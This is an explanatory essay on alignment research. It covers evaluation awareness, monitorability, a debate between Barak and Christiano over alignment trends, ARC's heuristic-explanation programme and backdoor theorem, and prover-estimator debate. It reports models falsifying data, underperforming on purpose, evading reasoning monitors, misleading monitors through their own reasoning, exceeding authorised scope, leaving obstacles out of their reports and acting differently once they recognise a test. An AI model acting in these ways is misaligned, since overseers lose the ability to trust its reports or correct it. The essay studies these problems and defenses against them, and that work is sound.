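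Anthropic didn't find a single cause, but it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that rewarded stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, adding more of them halfway through training cut the average biased-reasoning score from 5.2 to 2.8, while the released model scored 4.1.

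Alignment doesn't automatically improve with capability. It depends on choices developers make for each model, sometimes using tests too noisy to show what they are giving up. Later models did improve, as Barak would expect if developers learn from a series of failures, but the warning came from models' actions against real systems.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions this possibility in its chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

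It has also risen between released models, though the levels depend on the test. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found it in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. In Apollo's tests, the figure was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Anthropic also reported significantly more of it in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

A rise in evaluation awareness could create a false improvement. If a model recognises a share a of its tests, and misbehaves at rate r in those and rate u in the others, then the measured rate is

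m = a × r + (1 − a) × u.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises as tests and 10% of the tests it believes are real situations. If the share it recognises rises from 10% to 60%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 9.1% to 4.6%, although the model behaves no better in any situation it believes is real.

In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to study it.

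Experiments differ on how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts the results, and in which direction. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test modestly increased some misbehaviour. But when OpenAI removed every replayed task in which Astra or Sol had voiced suspicion, Astra's advantage grew slightly, from 53% fewer serious flags than Sol to 57% fewer.

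Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, every model that did severe harm had first concluded, correctly, that the situation was in some way fake. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reported that models that often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking them.

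This supports the extrapolators, but it may not last. OpenAI adds that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. Testers therefore have to keep making their tests more realistic to get equally informative results.

### Reasoning that reveals less

Developers also rely on monitors, usually other models, that read a model's reasoning and watch its actions. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from that reasoning and those actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than Sol.

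This was mostly because Astra writes less. It often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and it can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. It also has more control over what it writes. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In reasoning of similar length, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model with this much control might be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

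When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test without getting caught, Astra could evade even monitors built to detect this. It also sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and in one set of tests, a sensitive monitor with access to Astra's reasoning and actions caught nearly all the sabotage.

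A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In the Mythos 5 case, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat nothing as real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

These changes weaken the step-by-step argument, which relies on written reasoning to make elaborate sabotage difficult. They also make evaluation awareness harder to measure, since researchers can count it only when a model writes it down. Suppose a model recognises 20% of its tests and mentions it half the time, and its successor recognises 60% but mentions it only 15% of the time. Measured awareness would fall from 10% to 9% even though actual awareness had tripled.

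### After GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a release the company held back because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A newer model therefore did not continue the improvement, but this time the developer's tests caught the problem before release.

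*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary from November 2026, quotes OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, the version it did release. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. The commentary argues that equal scores mean developers are losing ground, because the challenge grows and tests become more misleading over time.

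### Barak's four graphs

Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) uses graphs to illustrate his intuitions rather than to plot data. In them, capabilities rise exponentially, while alignment improves more slowly than it needs to. Scheming stays low, which lets developers use models to monitor one another. Society's readiness for AI hardly improves, which Barak calls the worst news.

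Barak's research aims to make the alignment line steeper. He does not think current models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research. He expects the work to need many rounds of experiments, and says developers can't wait for AI to do it because they are already deploying models in higher-stakes settings.

When a reader asked what scale the alignment graph used, Barak replied that some kind of logarithmic scale might make sense, since each tenfold rise in capability should come with a constant-factor reduction in the chance of error. In the replayed coding tasks, for example, serious flags fell by a factor of about 2.1 from Sol to Astra. If people give Astra three times as much work, or each failure does three times as much damage, the total harm still rises. Anthropic similarly described Claude Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and probably its greatest alignment-related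 risk, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card.

Many of Barak's critics thought he had confused detected misalignment with actual misalignment. One compared current tests to a seventeenth-century balance that reads zero with a tiny shaving of iron on it. The reading doesn't show how little an iron atom weighs, because the balance isn't sensitive enough. Barak answered that tests and monitoring are imperfect but not useless, so the gap between observed and actual alignment is limited.

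| Possible world | Actual alignment | What tests have shown so far |
|---|---|---|
| A, which Barak assumes | Improves, perhaps too slowly | Improvement |
| B, which he says to watch for | Gets worse later, and developers can see it | Improvement |
| C | Collapses once models are capable enough to hide it | Improvement |
| D | Is already poor, and models hide it | Improvement |

The last column is the same in every row, so the improvement measured so far isn't enough to tell which world we are in. A critic added that companies keep training against whatever misalignment they can see, so their models will end up looking aligned in any of these worlds.

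Others objected to treating the low rate of scheming as a trend, because most theories predict scheming only in more capable models. One reader suggested multiplying four factors: how strongly a model resists correction, whether it has misaligned goals, how well it evades safeguards and how well it understands its strategic position. With three factors at 20% and one at 0.1%, the product is 0.0008%. Raising the three to 80% increases the product to only about 0.05%, but then raising the last factor to 50% increases it to about 26%.

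Barak didn't fully accept this formula. He defines scheming as covertly pursuing goals unrelated to the prompt, which is different from following the prompt badly. But evaluation awareness and the ability to evade monitors have both been rising, and they resemble two of the reader's factors.

### Christiano's reading of the same record

Christiano sees no conceptual gap between a model that breaks into another company's systems for reward and one that attempts a takeover, so he considers present behaviour already a warning of takeover attempts.

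He thinks a model penalised for bad behaviour might stop wanting to misbehave, or might keep seeking reward and try harder to avoid the penalty. He thinks evidence from the last few years has made the second outcome look more likely, though he isn't sure that further training will produce robust reward-seekers. A capable reward-seeker would have a reason to stop people from detecting its misbehaviour and regaining control, because they could then penalise it. Training could therefore reduce the number of flags without removing the motive to misbehave.

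Barak and Christiano both extrapolate from how present models behave. Neither makes a worst-case assumption here, which would mean starting from the least favourable plausible answer. Barak extends the trend in measured behaviour and assumes that tests and monitoring will continue to track actual behaviour reasonably well. Christiano takes a motive he sees in present models and asks what a more capable model would do if that motive survived training. He thinks it quite possible, but not certain, that developers will end up with reward-seeking or scheming models.

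### An observation that would separate them

On both readings, models should misbehave less when they expect someone to notice. The readings differ on cases where a model would benefit from misbehaving and has good reason to think nobody will find out. If Barak is right, misbehaviour should become rarer in those cases too. If models have only learned to avoid penalties, it should stay common there, or become more common as they get better at recognising opportunities.

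Researchers could stage such cases, but the results would be unreliable if the model recognised the staging. They could also keep records of real use and search them again later with better monitors, which the model could not have anticipated in detail. Barak's reading would gain support if these searches found little serious misbehaviour that earlier monitors had missed, and less with each generation of models, while Christiano's would gain support if the share of misbehaviour that monitors missed grew as the reported rates fell.

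Anthropic has done one large search of this general kind, scanning about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for signs of internet access. It found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. This mildly supports Barak's view, but the search covered only one kind of misbehaviour and wasn't designed to compare model generations. Monitors can also miss harm that neither people nor models can yet recognise, and the two readings would remain hard to tell apart in those cases.

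## What worst-case research at the Alignment Research Center has produced

By 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had found no training method that reliably produces the direct translator rather than the human simulator. Its researchers now try instead to explain why a network behaves as it does, so that they can predict its behaviour in untested situations and retrain it if they predict bad behaviour. ARC has since dropped most of the approaches in its 2021 report.

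The vault example shows why explanations might help. The owners can't tell from the answers in training whether they have the translator or the simulator. But a picture of the diamond has one cause when the diamond is in the vault and another when a thief has faked the picture. If the owners could recognise the usual cause inside the network, they could notice when it was missing.

### Arguments weaker than proofs

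A heuristic explanation is a mathematical account, weaker than a proof, of why a network behaves as it does. Proofs about large networks quickly become too long to find. Mathematicians also struggle to prove many conjectures, but they often form confident opinions about them by presuming that two quantities are independent unless somebody points out a connection. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the problem of making this "presumption of independence" precise.

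For example, near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. If "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about 6,200 pairs of primes below a million that differ by two. They are not independent, because n and n + 2 are either both even or both odd. Accounting for this, and for similar connections involving division by 3, 5 and so on, raises the estimate to about 8,250. The true number is 8,169. Neither calculation is a proof, and a further argument could change the second estimate too.

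ARC wants an algorithm that estimates a network's behaviour in this way and improves its estimate when it receives a better explanation. Its researchers have proposed comparing explanations by "surprise accounting". Suppose a network answers 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. The probability of doing this by guessing is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which counts as 100 bits of surprise. If an explanation takes 12 bits to state and leaves 3 bits of surprise unexplained, the total falls to 15 bits. ARC admits that the method is still informal and lacks many details.

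According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 account of the programme, an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network it explains, because only an algorithm has to use it.

### Why every behaviour needs an explanation

A method that relies on explanations fails on any network whose behaviour has no explanation, and a breaker would choose such a network. For the method to work in the worst case, every possible behaviour must therefore have an explanation. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle, after a phrase of the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Roughly, the principle is that if something would be an outrageous coincidence had it happened by chance, there is a reason for it.

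ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble strings of bits so that no two inputs give the same output. A circuit that works on 30 bits has about a million inputs (2²⁰) that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles well, one in 1,024 of these, or about 1,000 inputs, should give an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that none do is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

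The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has no such input, some short piece of advice makes a fast checking algorithm accept the circuit as special. For 99% of random circuits, there must be no advice that makes the algorithm accept. The algorithm can still wrongly accept a few circuits, so the advice doesn't have to be a proof that no such input exists.

Smaller coincidences don't need a reason. Hilton gives the example of a possibility that takes ten bits to specify and ought to happen 1% of the time. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance, about ten of them should happen by luck.

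The Hadamard conjecture is an awkward case for the principle. The conjecture is that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, wrote that mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true but that ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found. A counterexample to the principle in pure mathematics would make a breaker's story about an inexplicable network more plausible, though it wouldn't show that training could produce one.

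### Noticing an unusual cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the application closest to the vault problem. It would have four steps:

1. The owners collect many cases in which the camera shows the diamond and they are confident that nothing has gone wrong.
2. An algorithm finds an explanation of why the network predicts a picture of the diamond in those cases.
3. When the system proposes a new plan, the algorithm checks whether the same explanation accounts for the picture that the network predicts.
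4. If it doesn't, the algorithm flags the plan and the owners reject it.

In the trusted cases, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If a plan feeds the camera a false image, the picture would look the same without the diamond, so that explanation no longer applies. To notice this, the owners don't need an example of the trick or an honest answer from the system. The detector that Mallen and colleagues tested on their quirky models was related but cruder. It looked for unusual activity without explaining normal activity.

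One difficulty is that harmless plans can also work in new ways. If a system makes a million decisions a day and 0.1% of them succeed for a new but innocent reason, its owners get 1,000 false alarms a day.

Matolcsi described another difficulty with explanations that refer to somebody's goals. People often explain events this way, for example by saying that there is food in the shop because competent employees have the job of putting it there. But "a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or fakes the image. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or designs another AI to guard the vault. ARC agreed in 2026 that its methods wouldn't guarantee the alignment of systems that an aligned AI builds. It hopes to give that AI good alignment techniques, as it would give them to human researchers.

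Nobody has yet turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center wrote in 2026 that he couldn't begin to say how it would work, and that it was mostly on hold.

### A trigger nobody can find

ARC has made more progress on low probability estimation, which means estimating the chance of a rare bad output without having to find an input that causes it. Suppose people will give an AI 10¹² tasks and want at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe. The chance per task must then be below about 10⁻¹⁴, and confirming this by random testing would take at least 10¹⁴ tests.

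Testers can instead search for inputs that cause trouble, but sometimes no search will succeed. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a number, typically 256 bits long, and makes it practically impossible to find an input that gives a chosen result. If a network computes the hash of its input and misbehaves only when the result equals one particular number, testers won't find an input that triggers the misbehaviour. But someone who understands the network can presume that the hash spreads its results evenly, which puts the risk of misbehaviour on a random input at 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

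The risk is far higher if somebody already knows the trigger and sends it to the network. Developers would therefore want to remove the rule, and in principle they could do so without finding the trigger, by training the network to lower the estimate. But errors in the rest of the estimate could easily swamp a contribution of 10⁻⁷⁷. One ARC researcher said that small estimates getting "lost in the noise" was among the objections that worried them most.

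In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several methods of estimating the probabilities of rare outputs on small language models with one, two and four layers. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs and chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was then limited to about 65,000 runs, with which naive sampling would usually miss even the most common of these outputs.

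The method inspired by heuristic explanations fitted a probability distribution to numbers computed inside the model and extended it to rarer cases. ARC reports that it beat naive sampling but not methods that searched for inputs producing the rare output. Searches could find inputs that triggered those outputs, so the experiment didn't test the hash-like cases where ARC's approach should have the advantage. It also gave no evidence that the approach is the best choice for ordinary rare outputs. Hilton explains in the talk *Low probability estimation* that the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights.

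### A theorem about backdoors

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Xu, examines the conditions under which a defender can recognise a backdoor's hidden trigger when somebody uses it. ARC treats a backdoored model as an analogy for a deceptive model, which behaves well until it detects an opportunity to misbehave.

The theorem concerns a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with a function f that answers yes or no, and receives a trigger chosen at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker then replaces f with a function f* from the same class, which must answer the trigger differently from f but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender sees either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

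If the defender has unlimited computing power, a reliable defence exists exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. So a more flexible class can be reliably defended only against an attacker who can change fewer answers.

A defender with limited computing power can still win if the functions are easy to learn from examples. Suppose 10,000 examples are enough to train a copy that is right on 99% of inputs, and f* differs from f on one input in a million. The defender labels 10,000 random inputs with whichever function they have received, then trains a copy on those labels. There is at most a 1% chance that the examples include an input on which f and f* disagree. If they include none, the copy has learned f, and because the trigger was random, the copy gives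 f's answer to it about 99% of the time. f* gives the opposite answer, so the disagreement exposes the trigger. The defender misses at most about 2% of triggers and raises a false alarm on about 1% of ordinary inputs.

The paper also proves that no fast defence works for general programs of moderate size if secure obfuscation is possible. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it, and Winer says most cryptographers believe this is possible. This result matters more for a worst-case researcher, because a large network may resemble a general program more than a simple, easily learned function. The positive results also depend on a random trigger, and a deceptive model need not respond to random signals.

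Researchers at the Alignment Research Center conclude that studying a finished network may not be enough. They plan to monitor training and record each piece of structure as gradient descent adds it to the network. This could make the method harder to adopt. Matolcsi pointed out that a company that had trained its base model before the method was ready might have to train a new one from scratch.

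### Competing with random tests

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it says that whatever researchers can estimate by running a network on random inputs, they can estimate at least as well from the network's structure, given the right explanation. If M(x) is the network's output for input x, averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of

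ε² × Var(M(x)).

ARC's estimator must do at least as well in about the same time. The explanation may be at most a constant factor longer than the list of the network's parameters.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a word that ARC hasn't formally defined. Mainly, it must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, which is the rule Winer gave for studying models. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs, a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, because it can't assume that the other inputs give the same output. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, which the estimator would need in order to give the right answer.

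Structure can also greatly reduce the number of samples an estimate needs. ARC imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying these probabilities gives an estimated risk of 10⁻¹⁸. Checking each condition separately takes about three million samples, whereas waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. But if one hidden motive could make all three conditions hold together, the true risk might be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on whether the explanation includes that motive.

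ARC would let the search for an explanation use as much computing power as training the network. It considers this doubling of computation a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, although its 2021 report allowed only slightly more computation than an unaligned benchmark. It also asks for accuracy on average over the random choices made in training, and doesn't require the estimator to verify the explanation. These requirements are weaker than those in Christiano's original test.

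### Predicting networks that have learned nothing

ARC began with randomly generated problems, such as finding how much of a sphere lies on the chosen side of many randomly placed planes. Its most important result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights without running any inputs through them. An MLP is a simple neural network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.

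The calculation is easy for one neuron. A neuron that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise has an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, if its input follows a standard normal distribution. Estimating this average from 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006. In a deeper network, the inputs to later layers are only roughly normal, so the algorithm also tracks how groups of neurons vary together. Tracking larger groups makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

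For networks of fixed depth with n neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional only to n/ε², as long as ε² is at most of order 1/n². The proof covers neurons that compute polynomials, but the experiments used the ordinary neurons described above. With 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the largest groups did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code is slower than the counts suggest.

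The algorithm also estimated the probabilities of rare outputs, near two in a million, with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. A sample of that many runs would include such an output only about once in a hundred attempts. This is much stronger evidence for ARC's approach than the 2024 experiment, but it comes from much simpler networks.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent. They suggest that the estimates may get worse during training because the guarantees apply only to random weights.

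The programme still has far to go, because the theorem is about the average case and the outside review *Heuristic explanations* lists ARC's target as the worst case. A proof that the simplex algorithm is fast on random problems is little evidence that it is fast on problems an adversary has chosen. Similarly, the theorem is little evidence about the networks ARC fears, which training has selected to look good. Winer hopes to reduce the worst case to the average case by treating an unusual network as a typical member of another family, which the explanation would describe.

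### Thirty-two parameters

ARC has had much less success with trained networks. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks trained on simple tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest network ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, ARC said it couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the ones in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone.

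One reader replied that they had already worked out the accuracy of several AlgZoo networks directly from the weights, including one with 432 parameters. But the reader had kept the code private, so others couldn't easily check this. Explaining a few networks one at a time also wouldn't achieve ARC's aim of an automatic method that works on any network and takes no more compute than training that network.

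Winer's overview for the Alignment Research Center gives a candid account of how far the other parts of the plan have progressed.

| Part of the plan | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimate a network's behaviour without sampling | Works for some random networks, and ARC still learns important lessons from each new kind |
| Turn structure found during training into advice for the estimator | Many half-formed ideas, but no non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
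| Handle real inputs, whose distribution nobody can write down | A set of clear technical questions that ARC has spent little time on |
| Define the behaviour to reward | The most neglected part, in Winer's view |

Winer thinks continued failure to find good toy examples for the second part would be "a huge red flag". That part has to succeed before the theorem about random networks can help with trained ones.

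The last part has a problem that better mathematics wouldn't solve. ARC's estimator would estimate the answer to a specific question, such as how likely an investigation is to find something horribly wrong. It would never report that a model is trying to take over, though its estimate should rise sharply when the model starts trying. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, ARC acknowledged that this misses a takeover that no investigation would reveal. It hopes to deal with such cases by referring to the causes of what people observe as well as the observations themselves.

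### What counts as a brute fact

Matolcsi's main objection concerns facts that a network has learned from its data. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack", and nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation of the model has to treat the link between the two names as a brute fact. But an explanation that also treats "the model behaves nicely when asked" as a brute fact can't reveal that the model is only pretending.

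Matolcsi also worried about explaining too much. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model that plans a deception. He saw no way to direct the search to the facts that matter. When he left, he gave the full plan roughly no chance of working, though he thought it might produce useful techniques. He said his former colleagues usually gave the plan a 10 to 20% chance.

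An ARC researcher first replied that the best argument for the work rested on a more limited goal, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply to neural networks. The researcher thought such a theory would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this would require solving the problem of brute facts. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem.

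In 2026 ARC adopted a bolder aim. It now wants to explain everything about a network that works on a fully specified task, such as chess, and to accept facts without explanation only when they are about data from the outside world. It prefers these facts to be simple, such as "Obama follows Barack". "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would look for something simpler that explains the behaviour. ARC also now wants one explanation of all the structure a network has learned, and no longer plans to direct the search to particular questions. It would calculate the remaining random detail directly.

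This answers part of Matolcsi's objection, but it makes the first stage much harder. ARC must now explain chess-playing networks completely, although its best full explanation covers only 32 parameters. ARC accepts that the new plan is more ambitious and sees this as an advantage, because a failure would be easier to recognise.

Dmitry Vaintrob, another critic, liked ARC's ideas but objected that its plan relies on heuristic explanations more than any result justifies. He wanted less ambitious work that would test and improve the assumptions researchers already make when they analyse networks. ARC replied that his criticism was probably the best it had received since it began working on heuristic explanations. The theorem about random networks, published later, only partly answers the objection, because it shows that ARC's methods can beat sampling but not that they can explain anything a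 network has learned.

### Two bets

When Christiano returned to ARC as director in 2026, he reduced the programme to two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls gather on one side of a table, for example, physicists will eventually work out why, and their calculations will agree with the simulation. Nobody can yet do this for a modern AI model. People can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but they can't predict the rate by analysing how the model works. Christiano thinks AI models differ from the billiard balls only in complexity, and that the first bet is very likely to succeed.

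The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated patterns, and Christiano hopes it can find their explanations too. He puts this at less than even odds. The mathematical record may be too encouraging, because mathematicians tend to study patterns simple enough for people to notice, while gradient descent isn't limited to those. If the bet fails, explanations may exist for every network but be too hard for any developer to find and use.

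Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He also says that ARC would have a significant chance of recognising a failure within 6 to 12 months, because its bets are so specific. As of mid-November 2026, ARC's list of posts had nothing published since his return. The newest items were Winer's overview and the announcement of a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks, so ARC had not yet reported a result that would settle the second bet.

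## Combining the two kinds of assumption and dividing effort between them

An alignment method depends on many unknown facts at once, and researchers can assume the worst about some of them while extrapolating others. Suppose each hypothesis w about generalisation has two parts, u for the motives a model acquires and v for what a safeguard costs at larger scales. Researchers could require a method to work for every u in a broad set U, but only for costs in a range V that they have predicted from experiments. If the method works in all those cases, then

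P(m fails) ≤ P(the true u is not in U) + P(the true v is not in V).

Each term needs its own defence. Better evidence about costs does nothing to reduce the risk from motives that nobody included in U.

### Facts that experiments can track

Christiano's method already allows combining the two kinds of assumption. In *My research methodology*, he lets researchers declare assumptions about the world. He also expects most alignment schemes to depend on some numbers that can only be found by experiment, especially numbers that show whether a scheme is competitive. He hopes these will follow scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a quantity and the size of a model.

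Extrapolation is safest when developers will discover an error soon and can tolerate it. Suppose a safeguard adds 5%, 6% and 7% to the cost of training three models, each using ten times as much computing power as the last. Extending the trend by three more steps gives 10%. If the true figure is 40%, the developers will see it in their bills and can look for a cheaper version. If they had instead wrongly extrapolated a trend in the models' honesty, they might not have noticed the error.

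Experiments can also check a worst-case argument indirectly. In the comments under his post, Christiano said he would want to test claims that rest on the same kind of argument as the untestable ones. If an argument implies both that a model will be honest about undetectable tampering and that it will pass a test researchers can run, failing that test is evidence against the argument. He would also study how far measurements usually stray from a trend and what might cause the trend to break.

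### Assumptions that survive small changes

Dmitry Vaintrob, the critic who wanted less ambitious work from ARC, has suggested another way to choose assumptions. He was responding to an intuition that leads some theorists to avoid any assumptions about real networks. The intuition is that training may remove any feature of present networks that theorists rely on, perhaps because a model without it is harder to monitor, and that rivals with fewer restrictions may overtake developers who force their networks to keep it.

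Vaintrob thinks this intuition treats every assumption as "closed", meaning that it requires something exact, such as a parameter being 0, and fails if the parameter changes at all. An "open" assumption remains true after any sufficiently small change. For example, if a parameter is 0.02, the assumption that it is below 0.1 will still hold after a small change. An open assumption still rules out some systems, so relying on one is different from assuming nothing.

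His main example comes from physics. The atoms in a magnet act like tiny compass needles. Physicists can describe the magnet more coarsely by replacing each small block of atoms with its average direction, then averaging blocks of blocks, and so on. In a large class of systems, most differences in atomic detail shrink at every step. If a difference halves each time, ten steps reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size. Materials with different atoms can therefore follow the same large-scale laws, a phenomenon physicists call universality. This depends on an assumption called renormalisability, which is open because a slightly altered system still belongs to the class.

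Vaintrob expects something similar for neural networks. He predicts that theorists who study systems close to real ones, while allowing for some hostile pressure from training, will find simpler and more useful mathematics than theorists who assume nothing. A new network design or a large increase in complexity could still make an open assumption false, but he thinks people would clearly notice.

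However, he hasn't identified an open assumption that would make neural networks safe. Training also consists of many small changes, which can add up to a large one. A parameter that starts at 0.02 and grows by 0.001 per step reaches 0.1 after 80 steps. Developers who rely on an open assumption still have to measure how close training has come to breaking it, and a deceptive model must not be able to fake the measurement.

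### A flaw that neither debater can find

Debate between AI systems, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, combines both kinds of assumption in one design. One system answers a question and breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other challenges one of them. They repeat this until a person can judge a single small claim. Christiano later recalled that Irving always worried less than he did about the gaps in such methods, partly because Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice. Irving's recent work nevertheless includes a worst-case guarantee.

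Ordinary debate suffers from the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If the honest debater challenges a range at random each round and the dishonest one divides it into ten again, the chance of following the false claim through three rounds is one in a thousand.

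*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each subclaim is. Alice picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim again. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

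In each round, Alice's reward is proportional to

s × (outcome − p),

where p is Bob's probability, the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false, and s is +1 if Alice called p too low and −1 if she called it too high. She can also call it about right, which earns nothing. Until the last round, the outcome comes from Bob's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so Alice profits if his estimates contradict one another.

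In the example of the large number, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and calls 90% too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average of zero. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, as long as he gives probabilities that Alice can't improve on.

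### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem requires a measure of how fragile an argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of being wrong. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. A mathematical proof with 100 steps is much more fragile. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors never coincide, the proof is certain to contain an error, so ρ is 100.

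Let d measure how many times Alice splits her argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on her average reward:

- If Alice is honest, knows the answers to all the subclaims and has a ρ-stable argument, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For every strategy Alice could use, there is a Bob who holds her to at most (share of answers she gets right)/ρ^(d+1) + η. The margin η gets smaller as Bob uses more computation.

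With ρ = 2 and d = 3, an honest Alice gets a reward of at least 0.0625. An Alice who is right on 80% of questions gets at most 0.05 + η. If η is 0.005, honesty gets more reward, so training for reward should favour it.

The bound on a dishonest Alice is worst-case because it covers every strategy available to her, and it holds even if her argument is unstable. Instability only makes the method less useful, because an honest Alice with an unstable argument may also lose. The paper suggests having a computer check mathematical proofs and reserving debate for questions that depend on a lot of noisy evidence.

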